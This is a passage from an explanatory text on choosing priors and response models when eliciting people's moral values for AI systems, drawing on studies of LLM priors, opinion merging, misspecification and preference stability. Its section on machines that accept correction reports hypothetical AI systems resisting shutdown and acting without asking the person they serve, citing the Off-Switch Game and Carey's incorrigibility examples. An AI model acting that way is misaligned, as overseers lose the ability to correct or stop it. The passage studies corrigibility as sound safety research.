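The earlier evidence can also come from the same person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns to carry a cup or a kitchen utensil from ten demonstrations. The simulated teacher neglects some aspect of the task, such as how close the arm comes to a person, and the program tries to detect which one. The prior keeps what the demonstrations taught about the aspects that the teacher showed well. It is flat for neglected aspects, so the robot's questions concentrate on them, and close to zero for aspects that a language model judges irrelevant.

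Averaged over 20 set-ups, the robot's choices scored 13.0% better after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten, than under the standard method, which takes the demonstrations at face value. The largest gain in any set-up was 30.8%. But when the program wrongly marked a well-taught aspect as neglected, it discarded a good estimate, and the robot did worse than it would have with the correct label until the answers made up for the loss. Merker and colleagues also found a clear benefit in a study with 12 people, but they gave the program the correct labels, so the study does not show what happens to a person whose values the program has misread.

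If a program made the same mistake with values and marked a respondent's settled view as uncertain, the respondent would have to state that view again. A respondent who cared about something the program marked as irrelevant would be worse off, because a prior concentrated near zero takes many answers to shift.

### The pull towards the average

Any prior fitted to a population pulls each person's estimate towards the population's average. The amount is easy to calculate if both the population's values and the errors in people's answers follow bell curves. After n answers,

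estimate = population average + n / (n + noise variance / population variance) × (average of the answers − population average)

Suppose the quantity is how strongly a person favours the climber's autonomy. The population average is 0, the variance across people is 1, and the noise in each answer has a variance of 4, so the fraction in the formula is n / (n + 4). Suppose also that one respondent's true value is 2, higher than about 98% of the population, and that her answers average exactly 2. After four answers the fraction is one half, and the protocol estimates her value as 1.0. After twelve the fraction is three quarters, and the estimate is 1.5.

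| Answers | Estimate for a respondent at 2 | Estimate for a respondent at 0.5 | Protocol's stated uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The estimate for the respondent at 0.5 is within a quarter of a unit of her true position after four answers, but the estimate for the respondent at 2 takes 28 answers to get that close. The protocol's stated uncertainty is the same for both, because in this model it depends only on the number of answers. A rule that ends the interview when the uncertainty is low enough will therefore stop both interviews after the same number of answers, when the estimate for the respondent with unusual views is still four times as far off as the other.

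The designer has a good reason to accept this: after four answers, the prior halves the average squared error across the population, compared with taking the plain average of each person's answers. But anyone more than 1.73 units from the population average, about 8% of people, can expect a less accurate estimate with the prior than without it.

Minorities lose more if the designer then counts the estimates to see how opinion is distributed. After four answers, the estimates have half the variance of people's actual views. In this population, 4.6% of people are more than two units from the average, but only 0.5% of the estimates will be. A designer who relied on that count might conclude that hardly anyone holds the minority view and that the assistant need not allow for it. She could avoid this mistake by adding up the full posteriors, which include the uncertainty about each person.

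In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on real questions of value. They used World Values Survey answers on subjects such as religion, ethics and immigration from 5,652 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Their program condenses a person's answers into a profile and uses it to adjust a small language model, which then predicts the person's other answers. They tested it on 848 people whose data was not used in training, giving it about 130 answers from each.

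The predictions were right 65% of the time overall, but only 41% of the time when a person's answer differed from the most common one, even though nearly all the questions had just two possible answers. Such differences occurred in 27% of cases. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a program that predicts from the majority's answers will do worse where someone disagrees with the majority. The small language model also lowered accuracy, since the profile without it predicted 79% of all answers correctly. Still, even with 130 answers from each person, this system did not reliably predict views that most people do not share.

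VISTA can also choose its own questions and decide when to stop. It stopped after about 8 of 131 possible questions, with 94% of the improvement that a respondent's full set of answers would have brought. The 94% is an average over respondents, so the result could be poorer for those with unusual views. Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of people whose answers fit the learned patterns badly. In the bell-curve model, the designer would have to measure that fit separately, because these people can't be identified from the model's stated uncertainty.

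Another possible remedy is to give each group its own prior, so that the protocol pulls a respondent towards people like her rather than towards everyone. This helps when group membership predicts values, but it gives a person who differs from her group a new reason to complain. The benefit also varies between settings. Arcanjo and colleagues asked a language model for priors with and without details about each user. Details such as whether a household had a car raised the accuracy of its predictions about London trips from 47% to 62%. But telling the model a bank customer's age, gender and income made its predictions about credit cards 3 points less accurate.

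### Expert judgement

Experts can supply a prior when there are no earlier respondents. The designer asks the experts what they think respondents value and how sure they are, then fits a probability distribution to their answers.

Suppose Nadia hears from a sociologist who estimates that about 70% of the public put the climber's autonomy first, and who is 90% sure the true figure is between 60% and 80%. A random survey of nearly 60 people would justify about the same confidence. A critic can therefore ask what experience justifies as much confidence as that survey would, or he can survey 600 people, whose answers will outweigh the sociologist's opinion by about ten to one.

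Experts may know a subject well and still misjudge the people affected. Mountain guides understand the risks of climbing without a rope and have met many climbers, but they may have little idea how the rest of the public would weigh those risks. The clinicians who gave every pregnant patient the same utility function were also experts, but they poorly served any woman whose feelings differed from the ones they assumed.

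An expert may also confuse what people value with what they ought to value. A guide who believes that climbers deserve the final word might give the autonomy hypothesis a high probability for that reason. Tom's disagreement with him would then seem to be about what people value but actually be about what they ought to value. Tom can at least ask the guide for his reasons, which helps him find out which kind of disagreement it is.

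### Language models as a source of priors

Language models learn from a vast amount of writing about what people choose and why, and a designer can consult one in seconds. But the weights in a utility function have no natural units, so a model can't sensibly state them directly. Arcanjo and colleagues instead ask the model about familiar trade-offs, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. They convert the replies into weights, centre a bell curve of fixed width on them, and then update by Bayes' rule as the user makes choices. They tested the method with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on 100 people from each of seven datasets. The table gives the percentage of choices that each prior predicted correctly before the user had made any.

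| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model's prior | Prior fitted to earlier respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| New cars, United States | 33.6 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

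The language model's prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 points. The two largest gains somewhat overstate its advantage, because they come from the datasets where the uninformed prior did worse than guessing. On Swiss travel, the gain was 37 points over the uninformed prior but about 27 over guessing. The advantage also faded quickly, and on three of the datasets a single choice by the user closed the gap in accuracy.

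The researchers compared the language model's prior with priors fitted to surveys of different sizes. Measured by *log-loss*, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, it predicted as well as a prior fitted to between about 6 and 40 surveyed users, depending on the dataset. Measured by accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about 6 users on every dataset except beer. Such a prior may be useful to a company about to launch a new product, but a designer who can survey a few dozen people about the climber probably has little need of it.

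The language model's prior improved accuracy by only 7 points for car buyers in China, compared with 19 for buyers in the United States who took the same survey. Much of that difference arises because the Chinese buyers were harder to predict by any method, including from earlier respondents' answers. By log-loss, though, the language model's prior did slightly worse in China than the uninformed prior, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

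The more general problem is that the model is overconfident. The researchers also asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, to set the width of the prior. On the Swiss travel data, they had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the prior adapted to users' choices as quickly as one with a fixed width. Asking the model eight times and using the spread of its replies did not work either, because the replies varied much less than users do.

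In the earlier example, if the true standard deviation across the population is 1 and the prior puts it at one sixteenth, the prior's variance is 256 times too small. The respondent who stands at 2 and gives twelve answers would then receive an estimate of 0.02, where a prior of the right width gave 1.5, so her answers would have almost no effect. Anyone who uses a language model's best guess as the centre of a prior therefore needs to get the width from somewhere else.

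### Whose opinions a language model reproduces

The centre of the prior may also be wrong, and more so for some groups than for others. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) raised this issue by comparing models' answers with those of demographic groups in the United States. The problem persists in newer models.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min et al., 2026) had six recent models, including GPT-6-sol, play 640 Korean citizens who varied in age, sex, region and education. Each simulated citizen chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, and the paper compared the results with two national surveys. The share of GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens who chose a given position differed from the share in the corresponding real group by 29 percentage points on average. On one question about work and family, all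 the simulated citizens took a side that only 61% of real respondents took.

The differences between simulated groups did not match those between real groups either. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured a position more than another did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times. Simulated people within a group were also too alike. On the surveys' original questions, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, against 4 to 8% for two real people. Adding a detailed life story to each simulated citizen brought the answers no closer to the surveys than demographic facts alone did. The other five models had similar average gaps, from 23 to 31 points.

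A prior built from these simulated citizens would serve dissenters in every group badly. It would be centred in the wrong place for them, and too narrow for a few answers to correct, because the simulated citizens resemble one another so closely.

Designers may get better results by asking a model to estimate how opinion is distributed than by asking it to play individual respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in the United States. It measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the predicted distribution to match the real one. The error was 14% when Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the distributions directly, compared with 27% for assuming an equal split between the options. Three smaller models, all trained to act as assistants, had errors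 between 37% and 46% when they played respondents, so an equal split would have been a better prior. The study doesn't show how well Claude would play respondents, because the researchers only asked it for estimates. The survey was also several years old, and the models may have learned from text that discussed its results.

The role-playing assistants exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold. Suppose two groups stand half a unit on either side of the overall average, and a group prior places them a full unit on either side. A typical member of either group then starts half a unit from her true position, the same distance as if the designer had ignored groups. A member whose views match the overall average starts a full unit away, whereas a prior that ignored groups would have placed her correctly. The group label helps only people with stronger views than are typical of their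 group. The versions of the same models that had not been trained as assistants shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size.

Some designers will already have public consultation results and want a language model only to condense them into a prior. Minority views can disappear at this stage too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which models summarised 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions. Every model's summary represented the opinions that participants themselves regarded as minority views less well than the rest. A designer who builds a prior from such a summary should therefore check it against the original responses.

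## When do answers overrule the prior, and when does the prior decide the result?

Any of these priors may be wrong about the people a designer wants to learn from. Enough answers will correct some kinds of mistake, so the common defence that the starting point hardly matters is sometimes right. With other kinds, the answers leave the prior's influence unchanged or make the designer confident of something false.

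### When answers bring people together

Suppose again that Nadia assigns a 70% probability that a respondent puts the climber's autonomy first, and Tom assigns 30%. They ask question B and others like it, and they agree that 81.6% of the respondent's answers will match her view. The respondent does put autonomy first, and 8 of her first 10 answers are "yes". Nadia's probability rises to 99.99% and Tom's to 99.97%.

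Their log-odds are still exactly as far apart as when they started, because every answer moved both by the same amount. They agree in practice because both are now nearly certain. This happened because both had given the true hypothesis some probability, their shared response model was correct, and the two hypotheses predicted different answers.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, presents it as a theorem about two people with different priors who watch the same data indefinitely. Let P be one person's probabilities for everything the respondents might ever answer, and Q the other's. Suppose that whenever P gives an event zero probability, Q does too. Then, as the number of answers n grows,

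largest |P(A given n answers) − Q(A given n answers)| → 0

where A can be any event that concerns later answers. According to Q, this will happen with probability 1. If the condition also holds in the other direction, it will happen with probability 1 according to P as well. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, put the condition in plainer words: the two people must agree on which events are possible.

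If the condition holds in only one direction, only one person has the guarantee. Suppose Nadia gives a little probability to a third kind of respondent, who puts the rescuers first, and Tom gives that kind none. Tom can be sure in advance that their predictions will merge, but Nadia can't, because if the respondent is of the third kind, her predictions will adjust to the answers and Tom's may not.

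The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly answers correct the prior. The language model's prior in the earlier example was 16 times too narrow, but it did not rule anything out, so answers would eventually correct it. With the noise assumed there, it would take 1,024 answers to move the estimate halfway from the population average to the respondent's true position, so the prior would decide the result of a five-minute interview.

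### Hypotheses with no probability

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero no matter how many answers come in. But enough supporting answers can overcome a very small prior. If Nadia had given the autonomy hypothesis one chance in a million, a respondent who put autonomy first would need to give about 16 answers to question B, on average, to raise her probability for it above 50%.

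Designers who give zero probability to a view that people hold usually do so by leaving something out, not deliberately. OPEN's list of ten features gives every other feature a weight of exactly zero, and the flight-booking assistant described earlier cannot represent a traveller whose weight on price is 2, because its weights stop at 1. Nadia's flat prior over utility differences from −4 to 4 has the same defect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it rules out anyone who would choose warned help more than 98.2% of the time, though some respondents may well think that refusing an informed adult is always wrong.

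Cromwell's rule in statistics is to avoid such zeros. It is named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule is hard to follow completely, because a designer can give probability only to hypotheses she has thought of. She could reserve 5% for "something else", but to apply Bayes' rule she would need the probability of each answer if "something else" is true, and she can't supply that without specifying the alternative.

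Nadia can still add a hypothesis later. If a respondent brings up the rescuers in an open-ended interview, she can write down what a person who puts rescuers first would probably say, give that hypothesis a probability and recalculate from the first answer. But she should have chosen that probability before seeing the answers, and a critic could fairly suspect her of choosing one that suits the answers. It would help to have someone who has not read the transcript choose the probability.

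### Confidence in the closest wrong hypothesis

If the truth is missing from the support, the probability has to go somewhere else. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, it gathers on whichever available hypothesis comes closest to the truth. Closeness here refers to predictions. If p(y) is the true probability of answer y and h(y) is the probability under the hypothesis, the distance is

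D = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / h(y))

This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero when the hypothesis predicts every answer correctly and grows as the predictions get worse. The hypothesis with the smallest divergence can still describe the respondent's values wrongly.

A faulty response model can cause the same problem even when the support includes the respondent's true values. In the first interview's response model, people who put autonomy first choose warned help over refusal 80% of the time, and people who put protection first do so 30% of the time. Suppose a respondent puts protection first but is so used to warnings that she chooses warned help 60% of the time. Her answers are 0.105 nats from the model's predictions under the autonomy hypothesis and 0.192 nats from its predictions under the protection hypothesis. This time Nadia starts at 50% and Tom at 20%, and 60% of the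 answers they hear are "warned help".

| Answers | Nadia: probability of autonomy | Tom: probability of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 71% | 37% |
| 50 | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 99.94% |

Nadia and Tom now agree, and both are wrong. Agreement between people with different priors shows that their priors no longer matter much, but the response model they share could still be wrong.

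The result also depends on whether the respondent picks warned help more or less than about 56% of the time. If she had picked it 55% of the time, Nadia and Tom would eventually have become certain that she puts protection first, which is true, even though the response model would still have been badly wrong about her. At 57%, they would have become certain of the opposite.

Nadia can't detect any of this from the posterior, because Bayes' rule only compares the available hypotheses with one another. She could find the problem by comparing the answers with each hypothesis's predictions. Out of 100 answers, the autonomy hypothesis predicts about 80 for warned help and the protection hypothesis about 30, so a count of 60 would be extremely unlikely under either. If she responded by letting the utility difference take any value, the Bradley–Terry model would fit the 60% perfectly, with warned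 help 0.41 units better than refusal. She would then find no mismatch, even though the respondent still puts protection first.

### How accurate does a response model have to be?

No response model is perfectly accurate, so a designer needs to know whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the result. Most research on this question concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers a person's reward function from a series of their actions. The program uses a behavioural model instead of a response model, and usually assumes that people act optimally apart from random errors.

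Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order) to 1 (they are exact opposites). They prove that, for any behavioural model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, an arbitrarily small difference between the model and the person's behaviour can produce an error arbitrarily close to 1 in the inferred reward function.

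When a respondent's choices are almost evenly split, a small error in the response model can reverse her inferred ranking. Choosing warned help over refusal 51% of the time implies a slight preference for warned help, while choosing it 49% of the time implies a slight preference for refusal, so an error of two percentage points can be enough. If she is nearly indifferent, the mistake matters little to her. But if she cares a great deal and her answers are close to random because the question confused her, the mistake is serious.

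Skalse and Abate also study particular errors, including errors in the discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies a reward that comes one step later. If the behavioural model has this number wrong by any amount, there is no guarantee of an error below 0.5, a distance at which the two reward functions have almost nothing in common. Suppose a reward function gives someone 95 points for entering a situation and takes away 100 points when she leaves it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gain and the loss cancel, so they have no effect on what she does. With a factor of 0.96, they leave a net loss of 1 point. If both amounts were a million times larger, they would still cancel at 0.95, but at 0.96 the net loss would be a million points and could outweigh everything else she cares about.

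Time plays little part when someone compares two replies, so the discount factor may matter less for questionnaires than for observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors about what a person's actions lead to, and this applies more directly to questionnaires. A respondent may choose help with a warning because she thinks the climber will go whatever the assistant does, and would rather he went with good advice. A designer who assumes that a refusal would keep the climber at home will conclude that she chose it out of respect for his autonomy. The designer could check this by adding one question about what she expects the climber to do.

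Some errors are harmless. For example, in the standard model in which people make random mistakes, misjudging how often they make them doesn't change the ranking of rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their guarantees might be easier to obtain if the designer could exclude some reward functions in advance, though she would have to be sure that none of them was the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a bad case: for any set of recorded actions drawn from a continuous range, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward function the program would get badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that happen to be in the record, and they consider it unlikely to occur in practice. Under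 two further conditions, they prove that

average squared error ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the one in Berk's result, averaged over the situations the person meets. One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other is *strong log-concavity*, and the constant c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, strong log-concavity means that the link between reward and choice never reverses. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not lead her to choose vanilla.

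The larger c is, the tighter the bound. In the Bradley–Terry model with one utility difference to learn, c is at most the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the support, where p is the chance of choosing the first option. If utility differences stay within 1.39 units, p stays between 20% and 80%, and the bound on squared error is at least 12.5 times the divergence. If they can reach 4 units, the bound is at least 113 times the divergence. If utility differences have no limit, there is no bound. A designer who widens the support to avoid ruling anyone out weakens this guarantee.

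Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in the inferred reward in simulations of navigation tasks and of a game in which players land a spacecraft. The simulated players had biases such as short-sightedness or too much faith in their control over chance. The researchers then recorded 10 people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed behaviour step by step towards the imitation, the error in the inferred reward shrank. But the reward in the landing game had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad, and the assumed model was always a mixture of near-perfect play and the imitation. A designer improving a model of moral judgment can't move it directly towards people's actual behaviour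 in this way.

Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward function is rare in practice, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues mention a simple navigation problem where it fails, and warn that someone who relied on the bound there could make terrible inferences without knowing it. The two groups also disagree about what counts as a large error. For the respondent at 51% or 49%, the two utility differences are only 0.08 units apart, which is trivial by Hong's measure. Skalse and Abate's measure gives the maximum distance, because the ranking is reversed. Hong's results offer some reassurance to a designer who only needs to avoid serious mistakes about the climber, provided her response model is reasonably accurate. If she plans to build a system that pursues the inferred values as far as it can, Skalse and Abate's measure is safer.

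### When different values predict the same answers

Suppose a respondent usually chooses warned help over help without a warning. Nadia gives an 80% probability to the hypothesis that the respondent values the warning. Tom gives that hypothesis 20%, and thinks it more likely that she picks the reply she is used to. Both hypotheses predict that she will choose warned help 80% of the time. Each answer multiplies the odds between them by

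P(answer given that she values the warning) / P(answer given habit) = 1

After a thousand answers Nadia is still at 80% and Tom is still at 20%.

This does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins, whose theorem is about people's predictions, not their explanations. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996) describe the result as saying that predictions of future events become close. Nadia and Tom already agree about every answer the respondent will give. But if the climber asks the assistant to drop the warning, the assistant has to act on one of their explanations, and the prior will decide which.

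Whether answers can identify what someone wants depends on the questions as well as on the respondent. Varying the default reply, as suggested earlier, would help to separate these two hypotheses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a similar result by Cao and colleagues, who found that observing someone in several environments can reduce the ambiguity about what she wants. Whether any amount of variety would remove the ambiguity entirely is a difficult question.

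### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that knowing everything a person would do is not enough to infer what she wants. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which describes how she turns what she wants into action, including all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her *policy*, which specifies what she would do in every situation. Even a program that knew the whole policy would know only the combined result of the two parts.

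For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the person's policy, so we cannot rule out any reward function from her behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action. To tell which one she has, we would normally look at what she does in other hands, such as one where she knows his cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this relies on many assumptions about people.

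Some of the combinations that fit perfectly are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, she wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, so she never makes a mistake. In a third, she wants to avoid those actions and always chooses what she likes least. Scientists usually reject contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, so the next question is whether a simplicity prior excludes these combinations.

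Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd combinations of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces the whole policy, so no compatible combination can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd combinations consist of the policy plus a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest. This remains true if the measure takes running time into account.

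A realistic account is probably longer, because it must include how strongly each bias acts and when. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how large the effect was for each person and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper presents this part of the argument as a conjecture.

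The argument does not entirely depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both parts of a realistic account of the respondent, so that she wants the opposite of what we thought and systematically acts against what she wants, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is about as long. Length also depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume one in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a difference of 10 bits makes one account 1,024 times as probable as the other, and no behaviour would change those odds. The choice of language could decide which account is more probable.

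Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning people's values is hopeless. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and hope that a few modest ones would let a program learn the rest from data. They illustrate this by looking inside the algorithm Alice follows. If she calculates from the cards, she wants money, and if she calculates from Bob's manner, she wants Bob. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what her brain states represent.

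Modest assumptions would probably rule out the absurd explanations, since neither Nadia nor Tom thinks respondents act to frustrate their own wishes. But they disagree about whether a respondent values warnings or is merely used to them. Both explanations are sensible, so an assumption modest enough for everyone to accept may not settle the question.

### Do direct questions avoid the problem?

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, asking the respondent whether she values the warning doesn't settle whether she does, because her answer is one more action, like her choice of reply. The planner covers both, so a planner under which she misreports her values can fit everything she says.

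How far an answer moves Tom depends on his response model. Suppose 90% of people who value the warning would say so if asked, and 20% of those who don't would also say so, perhaps because approving of warnings sounds responsible. A "yes" then multiplies the odds by 4.5 and would bring Tom from 20% to 53%. But if Tom thinks 90% of people would approve of a warning whether or not they valued it, a "yes" gives him no information and he stays at 20%. The problem is now how to interpret the respondent's words rather than her choices.

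Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that people's judgments about themselves can settle the matter. In the research they cite, people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument about which choice was rational. If preferences themselves change, it is unclear which answer a designer should try to recover.

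Direct questions are still useful because they rely on an assumption that disputing parties are more likely to share. A designer who asks a plain question has to assume that people usually understand it and have no strong reason to mislead her, which is something people assume every day. If she learned from choices alone, she would instead have to assume something about how closely people's behaviour follows their values. The parties can also test parts of the assumption behind direct questions, for example by asking anonymously and seeing whether fewer people approve of warnings. If Tom suspects that respondents want to sound responsible, such a test gives him a reason to revise his figure of 90%. It would not satisfy someone who thought that people deceive themselves in private too.

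### What language models infer from ambiguous choices

A language model that predicts what someone wants faces the same ambiguity, and nobody has written down its prior. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which way models lean when the ambiguity is complete. It shows a model a series of choices in which a user always prefers options that combine a certain value with a certain superficial feature. For instance, she might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that puts justice first and uses informal language. The value and the style explain her choices equally well. The model then predicts which option she would choose from a new pair in which the styles are swapped.

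Nine models each answered 12,000 such questions. On average, they chose the option with the user's value 30% of the time and the one with her preferred style 70% of the time. The rate of choosing her value ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

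The number of examples made almost no difference. The average was 31% with the fewest and 30% with 40. This is expected when the hypotheses are not identifiable. Every extra example fitted both explanations equally well, so the model's initial inclination decided the result.

For the same reason, 30% is not an error rate. The examples contained no evidence that the user cared more about the value than the style, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting by the value is not always reasonable. When they asked people to predict users' choices, people picked the option with the user's value 91% of the time, but they already knew what the user valued, so 91% is not a human score on the same task.

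More worryingly, the average rose only to 33% when the researchers explicitly told the models to go by the underlying value. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, and their written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. The models did well when told which values the options represented, which suggests that they had trouble working out the value from the examples.

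Suppose a designer collects judgments about the climber, and all the replies that respect his autonomy happen to be chatty. A model trained on these judgments might later favour a chatty refusal over a formal reply that helps. The designer can prevent this by writing formal and chatty versions of every reply, so that the judgments show which feature matters. But she can do this only for the features she thinks of, and she may miss some.

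### Machines that accept correction

The same failures matter when a machine uses what it has learned to decide whether to obey. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The paper shows that the machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to let the person decide.

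Suppose an assistant that manages the climber's bookings is thinking of cancelling his trip because of a bad forecast. It assigns an 80% probability that cancelling would leave him 1 unit better off, and a 20% probability that it would leave him 2 units worse off. Cancelling without asking is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units on average. If the assistant asks first and the climber always knows what is good for him, he will allow the cancellation only when it helps, so leaving the decision to him is worth more, at 0.8 units on average.

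The assistant can still have reason to ask if the climber sometimes makes mistakes. If he makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, asking is worth 0.68 units. But if the assistant is certain that cancelling is good for him, cancelling at once is worth 1 and asking is worth only 0.9, so it will cancel without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes overrule people, giving the example of a self-driving car with a toddler on board. They warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be little use. They left the effects of a misspecified model to later work.

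*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) takes up that question. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a formal version of the assistance games described earlier. In Carey's examples, the machine is uncertain about the human's values and has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that reverses the sign of part of the reward. The faulty machine considers two possible sets of human values, but the error makes a harmful action look good under both, so resolving its uncertainty would not change its decision. When the human tells it to shut down, it treats the instruction as one of the occasional mistakes it expects humans to make.

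In the first example with a shutdown button, the fault causes a loss of 50 units in 5% of cases, or 2.5 units on average. The best possible outcome is worth only 2 units, so no instructions from the human can make the machine worth running. Carey says a wrong prior could cause the same problem, and that the machine's beliefs will then not converge on the truth no matter how long it watches.

Forcing the machine to shut down on command solves the problem in the simplest case, where the human can expect to gain 0.9 units. This fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the command works. If the machine is instead rewarded for shutting down, a large enough reward makes even a sound machine switch itself off.

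Carey built these examples to show that deference can fail, so they don't indicate how often it would. They do weaken the case for relying on uncertainty alone. Carey recommends making obedience to a shutdown command depend on something much smaller than a whole prior and reward model, such as a single module that engineers can check. Someone who disputes the prior would have good reason to want this too, because the command would still work if the prior were wrong.

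## What if moral preferences are unstable or shaped by the questions?

So far, every respondent has had settled values before the interview and kept them throughout. Suppose instead that Nadia asks a respondent on Monday whether warned help or refusal is the better reply to the climber, and the respondent chooses warned help. When Nadia asks again a week later, the respondent chooses refusal. Nadia could explain the change in at least four ways, each of which calls for a different response model.

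### Four explanations for a changed answer

The respondent may have made a random error, such as misreading the question. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for this. If she picks warned help 80% of the time, two answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time. Nadia can average out the errors by asking more questions.

The respondent may be undecided. If Nadia makes her choose, she picks one reply on Monday and the other a week later, although she would rather have picked neither. A response model for this case needs "neither" as a third possible answer, and a rule for what undecided people do when that answer isn't available.

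She may have changed her mind, perhaps after reading about a rescue that went wrong. If so, both answers were correct when she gave them, and their average doesn't describe her values on either day. The response model has to let her values vary over time and give older answers less weight.

Finally, the question may have helped form the preference. She may have had no view about climbers before Monday and built one from what the question brought to mind. An interview that began with the rescuers might have led her to a different view. In that case, there may be no earlier opinion for Nadia to discover, and the response model has to include the wording, the order and the earlier questions.

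This last possibility makes a disputed prior much harder to deal with. A critic who rejects Nadia's prior can normally reuse her transcript, because her prior affected only which questions she asked. But if those questions also affected what the respondent values, the critic's own questions might have produced different values, and he can't work out what they would have been by recalculating from her transcript.

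Asking the same question repeatedly helps separate some of these explanations. Suppose the respondent answers a question ten times and picks each reply five times. If her chance of picking each reply never changed, all 252 possible orders would be equally likely, and she would switch replies only once in just two of them. A single switch would therefore be good evidence that her view changed, though it would not show why. Most surveys used to train AI systems ask each question once, so they can't provide this evidence.

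### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed the answers of 52 people, who judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts varied to make the pairs harder to recognise.

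On average, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on the three that divided them. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Someone answering by coin toss would score about 59% over 20 repetitions, because the more frequent answer counts as the usual one.

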